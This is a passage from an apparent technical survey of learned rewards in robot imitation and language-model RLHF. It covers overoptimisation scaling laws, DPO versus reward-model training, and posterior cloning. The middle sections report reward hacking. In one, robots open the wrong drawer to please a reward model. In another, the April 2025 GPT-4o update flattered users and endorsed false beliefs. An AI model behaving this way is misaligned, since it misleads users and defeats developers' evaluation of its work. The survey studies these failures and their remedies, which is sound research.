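| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The abstract reports at least 90% success on five of the six tasks, but these medians reach 90% on only four. The conference website's version of the abstract also says the method improves π0.5 on all six, while Scherer and colleagues write "maintains or improves" in the paper. The more cautious wording is better because the changes on Nut Assembly and Hammer Cleanup are small.

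The coherent reward was the only method that avoided an initial drop in performance on every task. PLD, another correction method, dropped immediately on all six tasks and needed about 300,000 steps to return to π0.5's starting performance on Hammer Cleanup. ResFit was the strongest competitor and clearly better on Mug Cleanup. Its median on Threading was 0%, but some runs reached 96%.

Training used a true success signal, though not as part of the learned reward. The simulator checked whether the robot had finished and ended the attempt if it had. If the robot earned a positive reward for every step that resembled a demonstration, it could collect more by staying near the goal and never finishing. Scherer and colleagues therefore shifted the reward so that it is always negative. Every step then brings a penalty, which is largest for the least familiar actions. Success stops the penalties,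 so the robot learned to finish from the simulator's check rather than from the demonstrations, which taught it how to behave until then.

GAIL has a similar bias. Orsini and colleagues found that an always-positive reward did well on tasks where a fall ends the attempt, largely because it rewarded the robot for staying upright. A good result with an inferred reward may therefore be partly due to the rule for ending attempts.

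A real robot arm had to push a cube over a finish line while keeping it inside a marked track. The cube easily slips off the arm's rounded tip, so the arm has to keep correcting. The arm reached near-perfect success after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes at 30 commands per second, not counting the time needed to reset the cube. When π0.5 instead received 50,000 extra steps of demonstrations, it succeeded only about half the time.

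Some of this gap may come from reaction speed. π0.5 executes ten commands, which take a third of a second, before responding to a new image, while the small policy responds to every new image. A fairer comparison would have trained both policies on the extra demonstrations and averaged their commands without any practice.

### Pretraining the policy and reward together

Watson and colleagues had shown that a reward calculated from the clone works, but not how much the reward's starting point matters in general. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analysed this for methods like GAIL, which keep updating the reward during practice. They proved an upper limit on how far the learner can end up below the demonstrator. Cloning first shrinks the part of this limit that comes from a bad starting policy. It does not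 shrink the part that comes from a bad starting reward $r_1$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(V^{E}_{r^*}-V^{\pi_0}_{r^*}\big)-\big(V^{E}_{r_1}-V^{\pi_0}_{r_1}\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of rounds of practice, $r^*$ is the true reward, and each $V$ is the total reward that the demonstrator $E$ or the clone $\pi_0$ would collect. The first bracket is how much more the demonstrator would collect than the clone under the true reward, and the second is the same difference under the starting reward. If the starting reward is random, the two differences can be far apart.

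Shaping terms change both totals by the same amount, so they don't affect the difference between them. A shaped version of the true reward is therefore a sufficient starting point. One estimate of such a reward is $\log \pi_0$, which is the coherent reward up to a constant. With this starting point, the error term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

Cloning the policy first barely sped up GAIL-style training on eight simulated control tasks, and it made training less stable on two. Initialising the reward from the clone as well made training faster and more stable. The demonstrations came from trained programs, and Orsini and colleagues had found that results with such demonstrations can be a poor guide to results with human demonstrations.

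The theory fits the early drop better than it fits Jena and colleagues' final scores. The error from a bad starting reward is divided by $K$, so it should fade with enough practice, but their hopper never recovered. The proofs cover only tasks with a countable set of situations, and the improved limit contains a factor for how much more often the clone visits a situation than the demonstrator does. If the clone drifts somewhere the demonstrator never goes, which is when practice is most needed, this factor is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing.

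### Doing better than the demonstrator

A reward for resembling the demonstrator generally can't produce a policy better than the demonstrator, but a clone is usually much worse than the person or program it copied, so it has a lot of room to improve. On the Threading task, π0.5 varied too much in how it approached the hole. After practice, the robot lined up properly before inserting, and success rose from 14% to 92%.

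*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that such a reward can teach recovery from mistakes. The method trains a GAIL-style reward and a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of the robot's commands, on demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The robot tests small changes to the clone's plan in the world model, then carries out the start of the best resulting plan. All the parts are first trained on attempts by the unchanged clone, which should help avoid the early drop. On a dozen object-handling tasks, the method beat clones trained on the same demonstrations, and a gap remained even when the clones had five to ten times as many.

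The coherent reward can also make a robot more consistent than its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator uses a good grip 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and both lead to equally familiar situations. Halving the strength of the original KL penalty squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the good grip rises to 99%. But the weaker penalty also makes common faults more frequent. If the demonstrator uses the bad grip 70% of the time, the policy will use it 84% of the time.

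Scherer and colleagues give hesitation as an example of a fault that their method would reinforce. The penalty at each step gives the robot some incentive to finish sooner, but it is almost zero for the actions most like the demonstrator's, so a pause that the demonstrator always makes adds very little penalty.

The method also depends on what the clone has learned. Watson and colleagues solved some difficult tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone alone was ineffective. But when a clone trained on plenty of demonstrations still could not place a nut on a peg from camera images, practice with the coherent reward did not solve the task either. Nut Assembly was also the only task where Scherer and colleagues got a better result from ten times as many demonstrations.

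A reward for resembling the demonstrations would probably also have kept the detours in Ghasemipour and colleagues' toy example, since the demonstrator made them every time. Their reward was for reducing the time left to reach the goal, so the policy learned to drop the detours with practice.

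## How a policy comes to exploit the learned reward

A learned reward is never exactly right, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a small example. A language model wrote many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model picked the best. It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a score of 0.23. When there were 100 answers, it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model, which stood in for human judges, gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the tornado answer −0.34.

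Part of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true quality only 1 point above average, because the other point comes from error. This noise makes the improvement in quality smaller than the difference in scores, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

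Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors on unfamiliar behaviour. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score length itself highly. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is the main reason quality eventually declines.

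Human comparisons only partly determine how a reward model scores such behaviour. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same comparisons, varying only the random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but pairs from separate pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

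A behaviour doesn't need the highest score to spread. Under the KL-penalised objective used for summaries, the best policy multiplies the clone's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a type of behaviour $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the effect of a little optimisation is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)}\bigg|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

where both averages are over the clone's own attempts. A bad behaviour therefore becomes more common if its average score is higher than the clone's overall average. If most of the clone's attempts are poor, this is a low bar.

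### The rise and fall of true quality

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised cloned policies against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

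They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the clone. With the clone's quality set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted number, not the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how strongly exploitation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the clone, where its slope is infinite.

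The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at a distance of α/2β and a gain of α²/4β. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out how many answers to draw to reach the peak. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
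| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Sixteen answers give about four fifths of the largest possible gain. Going far past the peak with best-of-n also takes so much compute that few people would do it by accident.

Exploiting the learned reward is much easier with reinforcement learning, which can keep moving away from the clone for as long as training continues. Its true quality peaks at a distance of $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ from the clone, where the gain is β times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the peak is at a distance of 5.3, or a KL divergence of 28, and the gain is 1.59. We can't use KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the clone for the same improvement. The methods look more alike at equal *learned*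 scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

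These experiments are from 2022, and later work mostly supports the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found in 2024 that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so exploitation doesn't require a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve of width σ, they proved that the gain can't exceed

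$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the clone can't raise this limit. Doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence. For best-of-n, that means drawing about twice as many answers.

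Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain rose roughly with √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. With the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They used best-of-n and a calculated version of the ideal KL-penalised policy rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

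### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gold-model experiments treat the judge's preferences as correct by definition, so they leave out errors in the preferences themselves. Human judges may prefer an answer that is bad for them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual term for this is *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

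OpenAI trained its updates in the usual two stages, using several reward signals at once in the second. This update changed how feedback, memory and newer data were used, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user can in some cases make sycophancy worse.

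A small change in weights can be enough to reverse what a combined reward favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1 point higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.26. With 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and reinforcement learning starts to push the other way. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

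OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

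OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is plausible, but OpenAI describes its assessment as early and gives no results from removing one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can increase agreement with false beliefs that users state or imply in their prompts. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices can score agreement above correction, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. Suppose a clone agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 points higher than correction. With a KL penalty of strength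 0.5, the best policy agrees 54% of the time. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

In a case that came to light a year later, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to small incentives in training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. Later training then spread the habit to other modes. The habit was mostly harmless, but it shows how a minor flaw in one reward can affect behaviour well outside the setting that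 reward was meant for.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A robot can exploit a reward model by performing the instructed action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, which scores an attempt from camera images and the instruction. Opening the upper drawer counted as a *wrong-object failure*. The simulator recorded what happened, but Robometer's scores did not use this record.

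The cloned policy opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and the wrong-object failure rate by 11. Rewarding the policy for actual task completion instead raised the success rate by 14 points and barely changed the wrong-object failure rate.

They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table:

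| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (clone) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-object failures almost tripled with Robometer. The last row shows results for a remedy described below. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were so few attempts, but the same pattern appeared in simulation over eight training runs.

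An engineer could easily miss this, because success went up and Robometer looked accurate. Given one success and one failure by the clone, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong object, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Training made the problem worse because wrong-object failures scored far above the average attempt. They averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-object failures and successes therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that did nothing useful.

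Robometer can also serve as a success detector, which ends an attempt once the predicted chance of success exceeds 60%. On the drawer task, the detector triggered in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Training against Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the cubes and eliminated them in two others. Luo, Xu and colleagues had predicted all three results from the clone's scores before training.

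Other failures are easier to notice. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot practised a nut-assembly task with a general vision-language model as its only source of reward. The model often marked the task as complete too early, so the predicted reward rose throughout training even though the robot never finished the task.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to stop early, but somebody has to measure true quality during training to know when. On the fitted curves, stopping at half the best distance loses 25% of the possible gain with best-of-n and 15% with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the best distance loses all of it with best-of-n and 39% with reinforcement learning. These shares are the same for any α and β, so it is safer to stop a little too soon than a little too late. Stopping early would not have solved the drawer problem, though, because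 wrong-object failures increased from the first checkpoint onwards.

A *KL penalty* has much the same effect as stopping early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty made policies settle closer to the clone, but policies at the same distance from the clone had the same true quality with or without it. The researchers warned that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) could prevent overoptimisation with a KL penalty alone, but it had to be so strong (a coefficient of 0.2) that the policy lost a significant part of its improvement.

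An *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all score the same answer, worked better. Suppose five models give an answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0. The average is 1.6, so a policy could still exploit the one faulty score. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 0.88.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the judge and, in some experiments, flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With either cautious rule, they saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 70% to 75% higher when they were noisy. Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of quality. Both rules require extra computation because five models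 have to score every answer.

Ensembles appear to help less with real human comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n to choose summaries, the chosen summaries beat the clone's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five models with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining is expensive, and it did not remove errors that all five models shared, because an ensemble can only detect an error if its members disagree about it. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length.

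In the Atari experiments, the agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it received no fresh labels on their behaviour. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. By this formula, the second round alone provides half the benefit of four rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small language model and a gold judge. After one round, the true score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances, as long as the policy restarted from the clone each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked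 best but took more computation each round.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the clone each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a reward model. Restarting discards what the policy learned in the previous round, however, and may limit the final gain. The tower-building agents in the simulated house and RECAP's robots also went back to an earlier model for each round, and the finding gives some support to that decision.

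New labels don't help if the judges prefer the bad behaviour. More thumbs-up ratings from the same users would probably have made GPT-4o more sycophantic. In such cases, developers have to correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the clone's level. The penalty changes the rest of the policy as little as possible, but developers need a way to recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief.

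For the drawer task, Luo, Xu and colleagues put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place in the simulator, then used Robometer to score new images of the scene. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned a reward. In simulation, wrong-object failures rose by only 2 points, and success rose by 14 points, as much as with the true completion reward. This correction requires a simulator that can move the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

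They also recommend a check before training, which involves collecting the clone's attempts, labeling the failures by type, and seeing whether any type scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and gave the right answer in all nine of their studies. It only covers types of failure that somebody has thought to label, and the clone has to produce them often enough to measure.

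## Why a learned reward can add anything to imitation

Policies exploit learned rewards, and the reward model takes extra work to train, so it is not obvious why developers don't train the policy directly on the human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a puzzle about information. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from a fixed set of comparisons, and nobody supplies new judgements when it scores the policy's new answers. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither training the reward model nor scoring new answers with it can add information about what people prefer, and the training may lose some.

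The puzzle applies most strongly to language models, because their actions only append words to a text, which has a completely predictable effect. A robot's attempts add information, because nobody knows beforehand exactly where a push will send a block. Robots also learn from practice how to recover from their mistakes, whereas a language model usually can't delete a word it has written. The puzzle assumes that nobody judges the new attempts, so it doesn't apply to RECAP, where people labelled every attempt.

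### Direct preference optimisation

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective used for summaries multiplies the clone's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned around, the same formula gives the reward for which a policy π would be the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore has a reward that goes with it. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we put two answers into the Bradley–Terry formula:

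$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right)$$

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy until this formula fits the choices people made. Suppose the clone gives answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and a person prefers A. With β = 1, moving A to 20% and B to 5% raises the predicted preference for A from 50% to 80%. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

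Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and the two-stage route have the same best policies, regardless of the number of comparisons or which answers they cover. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy can through the formula above, and that the network can represent the best-fitting policy. Under these assumptions, both methods search the same set of rewards for the one that best fits the comparisons. In the two-stage route, reinforcement learning only converts that reward back into a policy.

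A similar result holds for demonstrations. In a simplified version of self-play fine-tuning, where a model learns to favour an expert's answer over its own, the average update is the same as in ordinary cloning, because the extra term gives all of the model's own answers the same reward and so has no effect on average.

### A tie that did not happen

To test whether the two routes perform equally well, Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia language models on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used. Both routes started from the same clone and used the same comparisons and DPO loss. The reward model was a copy of the clone with one added layer. In the two-stage route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The policy then trained on the top and bottom summaries as if a person had compared them. This method is simpler than PPO,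 but it still trains the policy against a learned reward.

GPT-4o judged the results against the human-written summaries. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Clone, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Clone, then DPO with two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
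| Clone, then practice against the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Clone, then DPO, then practice | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training against a learned reward model beat DPO by about six points from the same starting policy and with the same number of training steps. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved with further training against a reward model built from the same comparisons. Both methods used the same human data, but training against the reward model took more computation because it required generating and ranking 25 summaries per post.

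At least one assumption of the proof must therefore fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues found five explanations insufficient:

- Judgements of the policy's own answers may simply be more useful than judgements of old ones. But here the new judgements come from a model trained on the old ones, and in principle one could compute the best policy for a reward model without writing a single answer. This objection is an argument, not an experiment.
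- DPO may let the policy drift too far from the clone, because it controls probabilities only on recorded answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, earlier researchers had added a KL penalty to DPO and closed only part of the gap.
- The extra answers may make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, in the way that extra digits make a sudoku quicker to solve. If so, more of them should help more. The researchers nearly tripled the amount of practice data by adding posts, and the win rate barely moved.
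- Reward models may benefit more than policies from varied data. The researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which every summary came from the clone and GPT-4o picked the winners. Practice still improved the policy that had been through DPO.
- Reward models may be better at judging unfamiliar answers. The experiments support this. An ordinary reward model picked better summaries than the reward implied by a DPO policy, and the difference became clear as the number of candidates grew. But it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, although both models had the same starting point and the same data. Something still has to explain why one of them learned more.

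### Judging as the simpler task

The explanation they favour is the generation–verification gap. A reward model only has to score a finished summary. A policy has to choose each word with a view to all the summaries that could follow. With β = 1 and no reference policy, its score for the next word $a$ after the text $s$ has to match

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y} e^{r(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every summary that begins with $s$ and then $a$. Even if $r$ is a simple rule, $Q$ can be very complicated. Mazes are an easy example. To check a route, we only have to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one we need the right direction at every junction.

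The reward model may need less data than the policy, although the two were about the same size. Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they have room for both, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough for the reward model to find a simple rule that fits. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is good by that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple rule. Swamy and colleagues proved, under some further assumptions, that DPO would find the same policy as the two-stage route if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first.

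The two-stage route assumes that people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, which lets it learn more from a limited number of comparisons. This would solve the puzzle without creating any information. In the 2026 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues state that the two-stage route needs less data than direct training.

One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size. A better test is to remove the gap and see whether the advantage of practice goes away. Swamy and colleagues did this in two ways:

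- They made production easier by asking for two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. Practice then improved on DPO by about one percentage point at most.
- They made judging harder by using ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE word-overlap score. A model that could compute this score would need to know the human summary, and it could then simply write it out. Practice gave no improvement here, although a second pass of DPO still helped a little, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

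The two-word test is more convincing than the ROUGE-L test. A post doesn't reveal the exact words its author chose for the summary, so the reward model in the ROUGE-L test may have learned very little, and training against a nearly useless reward would fail under any of the explanations. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should also disappear with enough comparisons. It stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the size of the dataset, which they explain by saying that even the full dataset was far too small. All of these experiments used one task and small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

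### A challenge from Hamiltonian cycles

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also found that the reward implied by a DPO policy is often less accurate than an ordinary reward model, but they dispute that the generation–verification gap is the reason. That explanation assumes a policy can become a good judge only by learning to produce good answers, and they proved this assumption false. A policy can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin equal to β, the factor is about 2.7, so a clone that finds the right answer once in a billion attempts could become a perfect judge and still find it less than three times in a billion.

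One experiment tested whether a policy can recognize correct answers without being able to produce them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. A policy with a billion parameters was trained directly on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, it told them apart 99.3% of the time but wrote no correct routes itself. An ordinary reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

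Razin and colleagues blame wording instead. When DPO raises the probability of particular words, it can lower the probability of a paraphrase. In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When they reworded the answers, the ordinary reward model was always right and the implied reward only 2% of the time. On tests from a different subject area, the implied reward did about as well as the ordinary reward model or better.

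A policy constantly produces new wordings during training, so this could also explain why reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model beats DPO. If it does, it is less clear why the advantage vanishes for two-word summaries. Both explanations may be partly right, and the Hamiltonian result doesn't undermine the point that a model can recognise answers it can't produce.

### Training a model on its own judgements

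In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to use this gap without human preference data. They gave language models fiction-writing prompts and had a frozen copy of each model judge that model's stories. They first measured the gap with best-of-n, in which a model wrote several stories, compared every pair and picked the overall winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the winners to single attempts. This preference grew with the number of stories and was stronger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

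The policy wrote eight stories per prompt, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The judge started with one criterion from a rubric and received another every 100 steps, with the newest always given half the weight. The researchers introduced criteria gradually because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed target. When they trained on one criterion alone, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

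The trained models' win rate against their own starting versions rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

These results show that a model's judgements can improve its own writing, and that this works better in larger models. They are weaker evidence that judging is simpler than writing. Motwani and colleagues say a gap exists whenever the attempt a model picks from its own is better on average than one picked at random, which only requires judgement somewhat better than chance. The criteria also came from people, so the models had some outside guidance about what makes a good story.

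### What the clone never tries

The policy in the Hamiltonian experiment could recognise a correct route, but practice would have given it nothing to reinforce. Robots have the same problem when a clone copies too few demonstrations too exactly. Wagenmaker and colleagues define how well a starting policy π covers the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ by the largest number γ for which

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

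holds for every action in every situation. If the demonstrator uses a rescue move in 5% of cases and γ is 0.1, the robot tries that move at least once in 200 visits. If the move never appeared in the demonstrations, an exact clone has γ = 0.

Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere removes the zeros, but it also spoils actions that the clone has learned well. To keep the clone's performance, the noise has to be so weak that the robot may need an enormous number of attempts to find the missing move. *Posterior behavioural cloning* adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. It averages over all the policies the demonstrator might have had, giving more weight to those that fit the recordings better. With $A$ possible actions, and $N$ counting how often something occurred in the recordings, the average is

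$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator always chose the same one. After two visits, this formula gives that action a probability of 50% and each of the others 17%. After 200 visits, it gives that action 98.5% and each of the others 0.5%. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that mixing a small share of this policy into the clone keeps the clone's performance guarantee. The mixture's γ is roughly 1/(number of actions + number of steps), and no method with the same guarantee can achieve a much better γ.

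Motor commands are continuous, so on robots the researchers trained many networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations. They added more noise to the recorded commands where the networks' predictions disagreed, then trained the policy to imitate the noisy commands. After some practice, a value function chose among several actions that the policy proposed at each step. The reward was success or failure, with no learned reward model.

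| Test | Standard clone: before and after practice | Posterior clone: before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 22.2% → 36.3% | 23.5% → 63.4% |
| Real robot, putting corn in a pot | 3/20 → 5/20 | 7/20 → 13/20 |
| Real robot, picking up a banana | 2/20 → 10/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |

On the simulated tasks, the two policies started about equally good, and a clone with uniform noise reached only 47.6% after practice. The real tests were small, but their results were in the same direction. Both policies in those tests had learned from only ten demonstrations, all with corn.

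In one simulated lifting task, the benefit unexpectedly came more from having a good action available to choose than from wider practice. The researchers used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions afterwards. When the standard clone collected the data and the posterior clone proposed actions, success was 82.7%, as good as using the posterior clone for both. With the roles reversed, it was 29.4%.

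### New abilities or better odds

If practice only reinforces what a policy already tries, it may not teach anything new. The main evidence on this question comes from language models solving mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Researchers measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts usually fails on its first attempt but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

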